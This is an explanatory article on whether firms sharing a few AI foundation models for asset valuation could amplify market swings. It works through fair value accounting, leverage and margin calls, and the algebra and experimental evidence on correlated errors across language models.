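# Could widely shared AI valuation models amplify market booms and busts?

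## How assets are valued and where AI comes in

Asset valuation means putting a money figure on something a person or firm owns, such as a house, a loan, a bond or a share in a company. Valuing a share that trades every second on a stock exchange is trivial, because anyone can look up the last price. Many other assets are harder to value because they rarely trade. A given house may sell once in a decade, and many loans to companies are never sold before they are repaid. Somebody has to estimate what these assets are worth, and lenders, funds, insurers and investors increasingly use AI systems to do it. Many of those systems rest on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that other firms build products on. If one of these models is wrong about an asset, many firms may misvalue it on the same day and in the same direction. Whether that could push whole markets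 up and down depends on how firms record values and what they must then do as a result.

### One bond, two values

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond made out of home loans, so it receives the homeowners' monthly payments. A year later, the homeowners have repaid $10 of what they borrowed, and the bank has that $10 in cash. Meanwhile, house prices have slipped, investors have grown wary of home loans, and similar bonds now sell for 90 cents per dollar still owed.

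Under historical cost, which is the price originally paid, adjusted for repayments and recognised losses, the bank records the bond at $90. Under fair value, it records the bond at $81. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules for much of the world outside the United States, defines fair value as the price that a sale would bring today in an orderly transaction between market participants. According to the summary of the IASB's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2011), the owner's intention to hold an asset does not affect its fair value, so the bond is valued at $81 even if the bank is certain it will keep it until the last homeowner has paid.

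Bankers and their creditors understandably disagree about this. If the homeowners all pay, the bank will collect its $90 and the lower figure will look like a false alarm. If the bank needs cash on Monday, it will get $81. The 2008 crisis turned the disagreement into a long dispute that is still not quite over.

Historical cost accounting still requires some losses to be recorded before a sale. Under the impairment test described in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009), a lender must write a loan down when it will probably not collect everything due. Gains stay out of the accounts until the owner sells. Historical cost therefore doesn't reflect a boom and tends to reflect a bust late.

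An asset's mark is the value at which a firm currently records it, and marking an asset down means lowering that value. The source of a fair value mark depends on how much trading there is, and since 2006 US rules have ranked the possible sources in three levels. If the identical bond trades in an active market, the bank must use the quoted price (Level 1). If only similar bonds trade, the bank puts their prices and market interest rates into a model (Level 2). If hardly anything trades, the bank runs the model on its own assumptions about how many homeowners will default and how much their houses will then sell for (Level 3).

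An asset can move down this ranking even if the asset itself doesn't change. Laux and Leuz found that quoted prices supplied 34 percent of the fair values on the books of US bank holding companies in early 2007 and 19 percent two years later, while the Level 3 share rose from about 9 to 13 percent. Banks relied more on models as trading dried up, when the models' estimates were hard to check.

### Where the loss goes

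The bank in the example is $9 worse off on paper. Whether anyone has to react depends on how the bank classified the bond when it bought it. US accounting has three categories for debt securities, which the accounting firm PwC compares in its guidance. If the bank holds the bond for trading, it records the bond at $81 and deducts the $9 from this year's profit. If the bond is "available for sale", the bank also records it at $81, but the loss goes to a separate line in shareholders' equity instead of reducing profit. If the bond is "held to maturity", it stays at $90 and the loss appears only in the notes to the accounts, where the bank must disclose fair values. International rules have three similar categories, which ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, lists as fair value through profit or loss, fair value through other comprehensive income, and amortised cost.

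The choice matters because it affects leverage, a firm's assets divided by its own capital. If the bank has $1,000 of assets and $50 of capital, its leverage is 20. Subtracting the bond's $9 loss from both leaves $991 of assets and $41 of capital, which raises leverage to about 24 without any new borrowing. If the bond is classified as held-to-maturity, reported leverage stays at 20. Laux and Leuz note that under the US rules of 2008, even the available-for-sale loss did not reduce the capital that regulators counted, unless the bank sold the bond or had to acknowledge that the fall was more than temporary.

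A study by the US securities regulator, reported by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), found that financial institutions in its sample carried 45 percent of their assets at fair value, but that changes in value affected income for only 25 percent of assets. The *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile* from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, put American banks' unrealised losses on securities at $306.1 billion, including $98.7 billion on available-for-sale securities. The remaining $207 billion or so was on held-to-maturity securities, for which a lower estimate of value, from an AI system or anyone else, changes neither profit nor equity.

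### Who acts on a valuation

Banks act on valuations because supervisors generally start from a bank's published accounts when they measure its capital. A loss recorded there can leave the bank with less capital than the law requires.

A fund has a more immediate reason, because it pays departing investors according to its latest marks. If those marks are too high, the investors who leave are overpaid at the expense of those who stay. *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026), by Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank that values such holdings, reports that several large funds lending to private companies restricted withdrawals in late 2025 and 2026 as requests mounted. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) that marks which look out of date give investors a reason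 to leave before others do.

Insurers hold many of the same loans. Private credit (lending to companies by funds and other non-banks) may make up about 10 percent of North American life insurers' portfolios, based on a rough proxy used by the FSB. Insurance regulators rely on credit ratings, so a downgrade may prompt an insurer to act sooner than a lower valuation would.

Mortgage lenders use a valuation to set the size of a loan. A lender that advances 80 percent of a home's value will offer $320,000 on an estimate of $400,000, and $336,000 if the estimate is 5 percent higher. Margin lenders, who lend against securities, also rely on valuations but respond to changes much more quickly, demanding more cash or collateral when the securities fall. Laux and Leuz stress that the amount a firm can borrow against collateral depends on its market value, not its book value. Classifying the bond as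 held-to-maturity therefore protects the example bank's accounts, but it would not protect the bank from a margin call if it had borrowed against the bond.

This can make valuation procyclical, meaning it strengthens both upswings and downswings. Higher house estimates support bigger mortgages, bigger mortgages let buyers bid more, and the higher sale prices feed into the next round of estimates. In a slump, the same loop pushes prices down. Even a badly wrong estimate has no such effect if nobody lends, sells or withdraws money because of it.

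### Three kinds of AI valuation

The oldest kind of valuation model estimates house prices statistically. US law calls such software an automated valuation model when mortgage lenders, or firms that package mortgages into securities, use it to determine what a borrower's main home is worth as collateral. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have their own models. Since October 2025, the federal rule *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) has required lenders to have controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, including testing on random samples. The rule covers decisions to grant or change a loan, but not re-estimating the value of homes behind loans a lender already holds, which a falling market would prompt lenders to do.

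The best-known house estimate is the Zestimate, from the American property site Zillow. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) estimates the value of more than 110 million homes several times a week from tax records, past sales, listings and seasonal trends. The *Zillow Estimates Guide* from The Close, a trade site for estate agents, gives the median error as 1.94 percent for homes on the market and 7.06 percent for the rest. The smaller error for homes on the market is not surprising, since the inputs include their asking price, which a person has already set. Zillow leaves foreclosure sales out of its data because they usually sell at a steep discount, much as accounting rules tell banks to disregard forced sales. Zillow describes the Zestimate as "intended to track the market, not drive it", but whether it drives the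 market depends on how people use it.

Valuing a loan that does not trade takes more steps. S&P Global's *Private Credit Valuations Under Pressure* (2026) describes the usual method for a loan whose borrower is still paying. On the first day, the valuer tunes a model so that the loan's future payments, discounted to the present, equal the amount lent. The valuer then adjusts the discount rate as the borrower's finances change and as yields move on a benchmark, a chosen group of similar traded bonds and loans. In an example from Levine's Bloomberg column *Private Credit Gets Marked Down* (2026), a software company borrows $100 for five years at 8 percent, and yields on loans to similar companies then rise by half a percentage point in a day. Discounting the payments at 8.5 percent, assuming annual interest, lowers the loan's value to about $98, even though the borrower has missed no payments.

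In this procedure, AI can read the borrower's accounts, pick the benchmark or produce the final figure. The last use is still rare. In a survey of 105 private credit executives by the fund-services company Apex Group, *AI in private credit firms* (2026), only 3.6 percent reported using AI-driven valuation models. For now, people make most of the judgements, and these vary. *The Valuation Gap*, by the investment firm iCapital, cites three lenders that marked their loans to the software company Medallia at 91, 82 and 77 percent at the same time. In *Daily Pricing Is Not Daily Liquidity*, the bond manager PIMCO attributes such gaps to managers using different inputs in their models and to the fact that nobody has to trade at the resulting price.

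Regulators and auditors dislike this variation, and a shared model would be an obvious way to reduce it. But the three valuations of Medallia would then share the same error instead of having different ones.

The newest kind of valuation comes from a language model. An investor can ask a chatbot what a company is worth, or a fund can have a model read the accounts and the news and produce a target price. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Union's financial stability watchdog, that such models can give different answers to the same question at different times. This randomness does little harm in aggregate because it tends to cancel out across many users, but a bias towards high or low valuations picked up in training does not cancel out. The paper also lists the widespread use of similar models among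 the features of AI that can worsen financial crises.

The holder of an actively traded share must value it in the accounts at the quoted price, whatever a language model's estimate. The estimate matters only if it leads somebody to buy or sell, and then the new price becomes the value that everyone who owns the share must use.

### From the model to the next mark

For the mortgage bond, the full chain runs like this:

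1. A model produces an estimate of the bond's value, lower than the last one.
2. The bank adopts the estimate as its mark.
3. A rule, such as a capital requirement or a margin agreement, turns the lower mark into a need for cash or for lower leverage.
4. The bank sells bonds to meet the rule, whether or not it thinks the price is good.
5. The sale pushes down the market price.
6. The lower price enters the model as fresh data, and the next mark is lower again.

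The house estimate has a similar loop, with mortgage lending in place of forced sales. The opinion of a share leads directly to a trade, skipping the second and third steps. The risk that shares of AI companies are themselves overpriced is separate and would exist even if no firm used AI to value anything.

The question, then, is whether prices would swing further when many firms take their valuations from a shared model than when each firm makes its own. Two conditions have to hold, and the first is that the errors are common. Suppose that N firms each hold the same amount of an asset, that each firm's valuation has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and that the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of their average valuation is then

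σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

When 100 firms each value an asset with a typical error of 10 percent, the average of their valuations is off by about 1 percent if the errors are unrelated, about 7 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and the full 10 percent if all the firms copy one model. If they all switched to a much better shared model, with a typical error of only 3 percent, each firm would be more accurate, but the average would be off by 3 percent, three times as much as when the errors were unrelated. Real firms already look to many of the same benchmarks, so their errors are never completely unrelated, and the average would worsen by less or might not worsen at all. Delay also counts as an error. If a shared model is slow to register bad news, every user's valuation stays too high until the model catches up, and then they all fall together.

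The second condition is that the marks make firms trade. If a bank will hold a bond to maturity and has not borrowed against it, a shared error in the bond's value normally appears only in the notes to the accounts. The same error in a fund that owes its investors cash next month, or in collateral behind a margin loan, can lead to a sale within days. The pressure to trade is weaker when marks rise, because no rule obliges a bank to buy. Higher marks lower its leverage and leave it with more capital than it needs, so it may choose to buy more assets.

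## How many firms share a model and how alike the valuations are

Firms can make similar valuation errors because they use the same model, or because they use different models that go wrong in similar ways. Surveys show roughly how many financial firms buy from the same AI companies, but seldom whether those firms use the models for valuation. The evidence on how similar the models' errors are comes from experiments, most of which use tasks that only resemble valuation.

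### Drafting aids and official marks

Most financial firms now use AI somewhere. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that the Bank of England runs with a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of British financial firms did in 2024. The share reached 86 percent in the 2026 edition, as Jakubowski reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). ECB Banking Supervision, the European Central Bank arm that oversees the euro area's large banks, puts their share at more than 85 percent.

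The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed firms worldwide and found that 79 percent had at least piloted AI to automate internal processes, a figure that includes any bank that summarises documents with a chatbot. It also found that 54 percent reported using AI for credit risk modelling, which is the closest to valuation of the uses the report highlights. A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, which affects what a loan is worth but is not itself a price.

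For market swings, it matters whether a firm adopts the AI's figure as its valuation or a person only consults it. Mortgage lenders officially use automated valuation models, although most of these are statistical models, not language models. The Apex Group survey showed that people still choose nearly all the marks in private credit. Cecchetti and colleagues report that European asset managers also use AI mainly to support human decisions.

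A model's draft valuation can still influence the final mark. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on advice they knew came from AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had. A valuer who starts from a language model's estimate and adjusts it by a point or two will keep most of its error, and the accounts will still show the mark as a person's.

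Few firms let AI act on its own estimates. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, describes the latest British survey. In that survey, 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

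Private individuals' estimates never become official marks, but individuals can trade on them within minutes, without a committee's approval. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions.

The headline results of these surveys don't list asset valuation separately, so they don't show how many mortgages rest on an automated estimate alone or how many private loan marks began as a language model's draft. Funds also buy estimated prices for thinly traded bonds from specialist pricing services, so many already record the same figure, with or without AI. The surveys don't show how many of those prices come from machine learning. A November 2026 European Central Bank study called for better data on AI use and warned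 that existing surveys are hard to compare because their questions and definitions differ, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

### Which providers they share

More is known about which companies supply the models. In Garvey and colleagues' survey, 63 percent of financial firms built their workflows on outside foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76 percent of firms, Google 57 percent, Anthropic 35 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek 15 percent. Many firms buy from several providers, and at least 33 percent must use both OpenAI and Google. Two firms picked at random have a better than even chance of both using OpenAI for something, but one may use it to write code and the other to read loan documents.

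Kohli gives two other measures of concentration. The web-traffic tracker StatCounter attributed 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 to one provider. Among businesses that pay for access to models, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found in 2025 that three providers took 88 percent of spending. Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of their squares, which is the chance that two randomly chosen users (or dollars of spending) go to the same provider. Kohli puts it at 0.66 for consumers and about 0.28 for businesses. Sharing is thus most common among consumers, whose valuations have no official role.

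British firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that third parties supplied 53 percent of the AI systems they considered most important. Only 24 percent said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. If a shared cloud provider breaks down, many firms may be unable to value anything for a day, but their estimates won't all become too high unless they also share a model or the data that goes into it. The top three model suppliers made up 44 percent of those that firms named, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

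Such shares can change quickly. Microsoft's share of the AI projects that banks announce has fallen from 37 percent in early 2024 to 18 percent, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking*. Firms in smaller countries may have less choice. Belling (2026), an official of the Czech central bank, writes in *Scaling AI in Czech finance* that many Czech institutions will have to rely on shared platforms and outside foundation models because their market is small.

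### From one firm's error to the average

The formula given earlier for the typical error of N firms' average valuation follows from counting. It is easiest to work with variances, which are squares of typical errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Turning the sum into an average means dividing by N, which divides the variance by N²:

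variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If 100 firms each have a typical error of 1 percent, the variance of their average error is the sum of 100 variances of 1 and 9,900 covariances, divided by 10,000. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance is 0.01 and the typical error of the average is its square root, 0.10 percent. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the covariances add 4,950 to the sum, so the variance is 0.505 and the typical error is 0.71 percent.

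Adding more firms barely reduces the error of the average in the correlated case. As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change, so the typical error is still 0.71 percent with 10,000 firms.

Another way to express this is the effective number of independent valuers, meaning the number of unrelated valuers whose average would be just as accurate. The average of that many unrelated valuers has a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

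effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 100 firms with a typical error of 1 percent each, the results are:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Typical error of the average | Effective number of valuers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.51% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1 |

Even a low correlation between valuers' errors removes most of their independence. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 reduces 100 valuers to the equivalent of nine independent ones, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduces the equivalent number from two to one. If the firms' errors already have a correlation of 0.5 for other reasons, moving them all to one equally accurate model increases the typical error of their average valuation by less than half.

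The same algebra shows that disagreement between valuers is a poor guide to the error they share. The variance among the firms' estimates is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ), which reflects only the error they do not share. For example, the three lenders' marks on Medallia had a standard deviation of about 7 points. This measures how much the lenders' separate judgements vary, but not whether all three marks were too high.

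Kohli extends the calculation to users spread unevenly over several providers. He models clients who take investment advice from AI agents. A share h of the variation in each client's view comes from personal circumstances and is unrelated to anyone else's view. The rest comes from the foundation model. Two clients use the same provider with probability H, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and this part of their views is then identical. Otherwise, it has a correlation of ρₓ, the correlation between different providers' models. The average correlation between two clients is therefore

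ρ = (1 − h) × [H + (1 − H)ρₓ].

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρₓ at 0.48. With the consumer index of 0.66, the correlation is 0.49, and the clients behave like 2.0 independent investors, however many there are. With the business index of 0.28, they behave like 2.7. If the market were split among very many tiny providers, the number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because the providers' models would still resemble one another.

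These numbers depend heavily on h. If personal circumstances accounted for 80 percent of the variation instead of 40, the first figure would be about 6, and if they accounted for none, it would be 1.2. For a lender valuing a company loan, any choice of h would be a guess. The value of ρₓ is better supported, because it matches an experimental result.

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five trades.

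Two models can both be right to buy an underpriced asset, so the researchers first removed each model's response to the price gap. They fitted a straight line relating each model's trades to the gap and kept the residual, the part the line did not explain. The residual reflects how the model reacts to trends, volatility and analysts, along with any habits of its own. They then calculated how closely the residuals moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

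Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals. Ross and colleagues measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The ratings, together with an indicator for whether both models came from the same company, explained 47.5 percent of the variation in residual correlation across pairs. With exam scores instead of ratings, the figure was 58 percent. The same-company indicator had no statistically significant effect with either measure, and two strong models from rival companies had more similar residuals than two weak models from the same company.

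The researchers also checked how much averaging over models helps. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models lowered the variance, but it could not fall below 0.010. The ratio of 0.010 to 0.021 gives an average correlation of about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number, the seven models were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and infinitely many similar models would be equivalent to about 2.1.

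The experiment is too small to show that sharing a provider makes no difference. If that were true, a firm could not avoid a common error by choosing a different AI company from its competitors. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, and a large effect could easily go unnoticed in three pairs. The result for capability is also less certain than its p-values (0.001 or lower) suggest, because each model appears in six pairs and the 21 pairs are therefore not independent observations.

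The figure of 0.48 also comes only from pairs of different models, so it applies to firms that have chosen different models. If two lenders send the same documents and instructions to the same model, they will get the same estimate apart from some random variation, so the correlation between their estimates will be close to 1.

The correlation between models' errors can rise without any increase in the common error, which is the part that moves the average. Suppose a model's valuation error has two unrelated parts, one shared with other models and one its own, each typically 0.7 percent. The correlation between two such models is 0.5. If a better generation halves the models' own part and the shared part stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.8, but the common error is still 0.7 percent and each firm's total error has fallen. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor on the average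 error rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks. They published results showing that the correlation rises with capability, but did not publish the floor itself. Several of the models they tested were small and cheap, and such models may answer more erratically.

The result is hard to apply to valuations mainly because the scenarios supplied the gap between price and fundamental value, so the models did not have to work out what the asset was worth. The researchers also point out that a residual is not always an error. A model that buys a little more when analysts are optimistic may be right to do so if the analysts know something. The experiment is decent evidence that different language models lean the same way when given the same information, but weak evidence about how far their valuations would miss in the same direction.

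### Errors on other tasks

Larger comparisons outside finance look at errors directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Ross and colleagues, covered more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so the excess is substantial but not overwhelming. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that such agreement increases with capability, as the trading experiment did.

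Kim and colleagues traced the agreement between models to shared architectures (similar internal designs), whereas Ross and colleagues found no effect of models coming from the same company. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models, which gave them far more related pairs than the seven models Ross and colleagues compared, so their study is the better guide to whether related models err together. The findings are also compatible under Ross and colleagues' own mathematical framework, which splits the residual into a part shared by models from one family, a part shared by all models because they receive the same information, and a part specific to each trader. Models from one family should then be more alike than models from different families, which would still not be independent of each other.

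Exam questions are a limited stand-in for valuations because wrong answers don't show whether two models would err in the same direction when valuing a company. If one model's valuation is too high and another's is too low, the errors partly cancel out across firms instead of adding up. Overlapping training data is one reason to expect that models would often err in the same direction. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a model with too few examples of bad outcomes in its training data will be unrealistically optimistic. Crashes are rare, so models that learn from the same history will tend to share that optimism and overvalue companies at the same time before a slump.

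### Different prompts, different data

In practice, firms give models different scenarios, write their own instructions, add their own data and sometimes adapt the model. Ashley Lester, the head of research at the index provider MSCI, writes in the same magazine as Belling that different language models can give very different answers to the same question. This is a fair objection to the idea that everyone will get the same number from AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea that firms will share an error, because their estimates can vary widely and still be wrong on average.

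How much private data helps depends on what the firms are valuing. Two banks that lend to different companies see different accounts, and their mistakes in reading those accounts will mostly be unrelated. But lenders to the same company receive much the same accounts and compare the loan with the same benchmark yields. Even lenders to different companies may use the same estimate of the yield that investors demand from an industry. In the example from Levine's column, raising the discount rate on a software company's five-year loan by half a percentage point lowered its value by about 2 percent. If a shared model overestimates the yield for software companies by half a point, every lender using it will undervalue all its software loans by about 2 percent, however good its information on each borrower.

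Shared information can also lead otherwise different models to similar valuations. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, commentary that misled every AI trader at once pushed prices away from fundamental value. Using a model from a second provider does not protect against a bad number in a data feed that both models use.

Adapting a foundation model leaves much of it unchanged. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) analyses trading systems that work in two stages. The first turns raw market data into features, such as "prices are falling fast" or "few buyers are left". The second multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a forecast. Two firms that build on the same foundation model would share most of the first stage and differ mainly in the weights.

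Qiu and Han prove that the difference between two systems' forecasts cannot exceed the sum of two terms, one that grows with the difference in their weights and one that grows with the difference in their features. When the features are the same, the forecasts can differ only because of the weights. Qiu and Han argue that this matters most in a crisis. In calm markets, different weights may be enough to produce a healthy variety of forecasts. Under stress, the forecasts of systems that represent the market in similar ways can differ less, so the systems may start buying or selling together after years of appearing independent.

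This argument is theoretical so far, and the paper presents its link to market instability as a hypothesis. If it is correct, a correlation measured in ordinary conditions, including Ross and colleagues' 0.48, would understate the correlation in a panic. Firms would find this hard to check in advance because the models converge in the periods with the least data.

### Human valuers err together too

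The human judgements that shared models would replace are not independent of one another. Valuers learned the same financial theory from the same textbooks, as Cecchetti and colleagues observe, and house appraisers in the same town look at the same recent sales. Valuers also buy much of the same software. The four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems have more than half the market, and the three largest suppliers of financial reporting and analytics software have more than 60 percent.

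When many people value an asset, averaging their valuations still leaves a common error of σ√ρ, where σ is their typical error and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If everyone uses one model instead, the model's whole typical error is common, so a shared model reduces the common error only if its typical error is below σ√ρ. Suppose that human valuers are typically off by 10 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, their common error is 5 percent, and the model must typically be off by less than that, which makes it more than twice as accurate as a person. The threshold is about 7 percent if the correlation is 0.5 and about 2.2 percent if it is 0.05.

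Whether a shared model increases or reduces the common error thus depends on how closely professional valuers' answers correlate, which the studies of language models do not measure. Ross and colleagues compared models only with each other. Professional valuers facing the same 64 scenarios might have produced a correlation of 0.2 or of 0.6, and the experiment would have quite different implications in each case.

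Research on forecasting share returns does compare models with people. Kohli cites work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people do. If a strong year for a share leads people to raise their forecast for the next year by one percentage point, the models would raise theirs by about three. Much of the earlier research on investors found that people already rely too heavily on recent returns, so the models make the same mistake to a greater degree.

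For booms and busts, this kind of bias is worse than a common error of random direction, which is as likely to dampen a market movement as to strengthen it. An extrapolating model is too optimistic after prices have risen and too pessimistic after they have fallen, so its errors are procyclical even if no firm is forced to sell. The bias would also be hard to notice during a boom, because the optimistic forecasts come true as long as prices keep rising.

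The finding is limited evidence about valuation. Chen and colleagues studied models from 2024, and later models may extrapolate less. They also asked the models to forecast returns, a task that draws attention to past returns. A model that produces a discount rate from a borrower's accounts has other information to use and may rely little on the price history. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. That figure reflects both shared accuracy and shared error, since two models that measured the sentiment of the same news perfectly would agree completely.

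A fund that asks a language model for a target price is closest to the conditions of the forecasting study, and a lender that uses a statistical house-price model is furthest from them. But the house-price model learns from recent sales, so it can be procyclical even without bias. If buyers overpay for a year, the model can accurately estimate what the next buyer will pay and still overstate what the house will fetch after the boom. Every lender that uses the model will accept the house as collateral at that inflated value.

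## How a change in value leads firms to buy or sell

Whether a shared error moves a market depends on how much firms trade because of it, which depends heavily on their leverage. A small change in value can lead a highly leveraged firm to buy or sell many times that amount.

### A 1 percent change in value and a 9 percent trade

*Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) gives the example of a firm that owns securities worth 100 and owes 90, so its capital is 10 and its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is also 10. The firm wants to keep its leverage at 10. If the securities fall by 1 percent, the firm has 99 of assets and 9 of capital, and its leverage rises to 11. With 9 of capital it can hold only 90 of assets, so it sells 9 and uses the proceeds to repay debt. If the securities rise by 1 percent instead, the firm has 101 of assets and 11 of capital, and its leverage falls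 to 9.18. It can now hold 110 of assets, so it borrows 9 to buy more securities.

For a firm with assets A and target leverage L, a change in value of r gives

trade = (L − 1) × r × A.

When a firm's assets A change in value by a fraction r, its capital changes by rA. At leverage L, the assets it can hold change by L times that amount. The change in value already accounts for rA of this, so the firm trades the remaining (L − 1)rA. A firm with a leverage of 20 sells 19 percent of its assets after a 1 percent fall in their value. A firm without debt has a leverage of 1 and doesn't need to trade.

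In a boom, one purchase can lead to another. Suppose the first purchase helps push the price up another 1 percent. The firm's 110 of securities become 111.1, its capital becomes 12.1, and it buys another 9.9. Two price rises of 1 percent have increased its holdings from 100 to 121 and its debt from 90 to 108.9. Its leverage is still 10, so it looks no riskier than before, but a 1 percent fall would now make it sell 10.9 instead of 9. Adrian and Shin argue that banks with spare capital also look harder for borrowers, and that in the American subprime mortgage market they ended up lending to people who could not repay.

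The same arithmetic applies if the change in value is a mistake. Suppose 100 firms have this balance sheet and their marks are typically off by 1 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the average mark is off by about 0.1 percent, as calculated earlier, and the firms' net trade is typically 0.9 percent of their combined holdings. If they all use one model, the net trade is typically 9 percent. The benefit of independent valuation may be somewhat smaller than this, because firms whose marks are too high may choose not to buy. Firms whose marks are too low would then sell about 3.6 percent of the group's holdings, even with unrelated errors.

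### The rules that set the target

Sometimes a regulator sets the target. Banks must have capital equal to a minimum share of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If the minimum is 10 percent, a bank with exactly that much is in the same position as the firm in the example. Banks usually keep more than the minimum, and the surplus absorbs small errors. A bank with 12 of capital and 100 of assets stays above 10 percent until its assets have lost about 2.2 percent of their value. Even then it can issue shares or make fewer new loans as old ones are repaid.

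Many trading firms also limit their value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Suppose a firm keeps its capital equal to its value-at-risk. If it has $10 of capital and its value-at-risk is 10 cents per dollar of assets, it can hold $100 of assets. If its value-at-risk rises to 12.5 cents per dollar, it must cut its assets to $80, reducing its leverage from 10 to 8, even if prices have not moved. Firms estimate this risk from past changes in value, so a shared model that revised its estimates more sharply than human valuers do would make its users' assets look riskier and tighten all their limits at the same time. But a value-at-risk rule doesn't always amplify shocks. In the theoretical model in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, it can sometimes dampen the effect of changing default rates on banks' balance sheets.

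A margin call comes from a lender. A lender that requires a haircut of 10 percent will lend at most 90 against securities worth 100. If it marks them down to 99, it will lend only 89.1, and a borrower who owes 90 must pay 0.9 in cash or, lacking the cash, sell 9 of the securities. The sale has to be that large because selling 1 and repaying 1 of debt also removes 1 of collateral, which reduces the shortfall by only 0.1. Lenders can also raise haircuts. A rise from 10 to 12 percent, with no change in price, requires 2 in cash or a sale of about 16.7.

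Something close to a margin call happened in private credit in March 2026. Private credit funds lend to companies and often borrow against those loans, a practice known as "back leverage" (Bloomberg, *Private Credit’s ‘Back Leverage’ Is Another Pain Point for Funds*, 2026). JPMorgan marked down some of the funds' loans to software companies and restricted its lending to the funds, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Restricts Private Credit Lending After Markdowns* (2026). The lower marks reduced the credit available and could have forced some funds to post extra collateral, according to *JPMorgan move jolts private credit as AI fears hit software loans* in the mortgage trade publication MPA. AI was a factor because investors feared it would take business from the software companies, but the coverage does not mention an AI valuation model.

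JPMorgan could do this because its contracts let it mark down individual loans before the borrower defaults, while most other big banks' agreements don't let them revalue the collateral in advance, according to The Daily Upside's *JPMorgan Leverages Unique Ability to React Proactively to Private Credit Woes*. If the other banks bought a shared AI model that valued every software loan too low, their lending terms would keep much of the error from reaching borrowers. If they also adopted JPMorgan's terms, the error could reach all their borrowers at once.

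A loan covenant is a condition the borrower promises to meet for as long as the loan lasts. Suppose a fund borrows 55 against loans worth 100 and promises that its debt will never exceed 60 percent of their value. The fund breaches the covenant if their value falls below about 91.7. At a value of 90, it must repay 1 in cash, or sell loans worth 2.5 and use the proceeds to repay debt. Ten funds with the same covenant will probably breach it at different times if they value their loans separately, but if they share a model, one update that lowers its valuations could make them all breach it on the same day.

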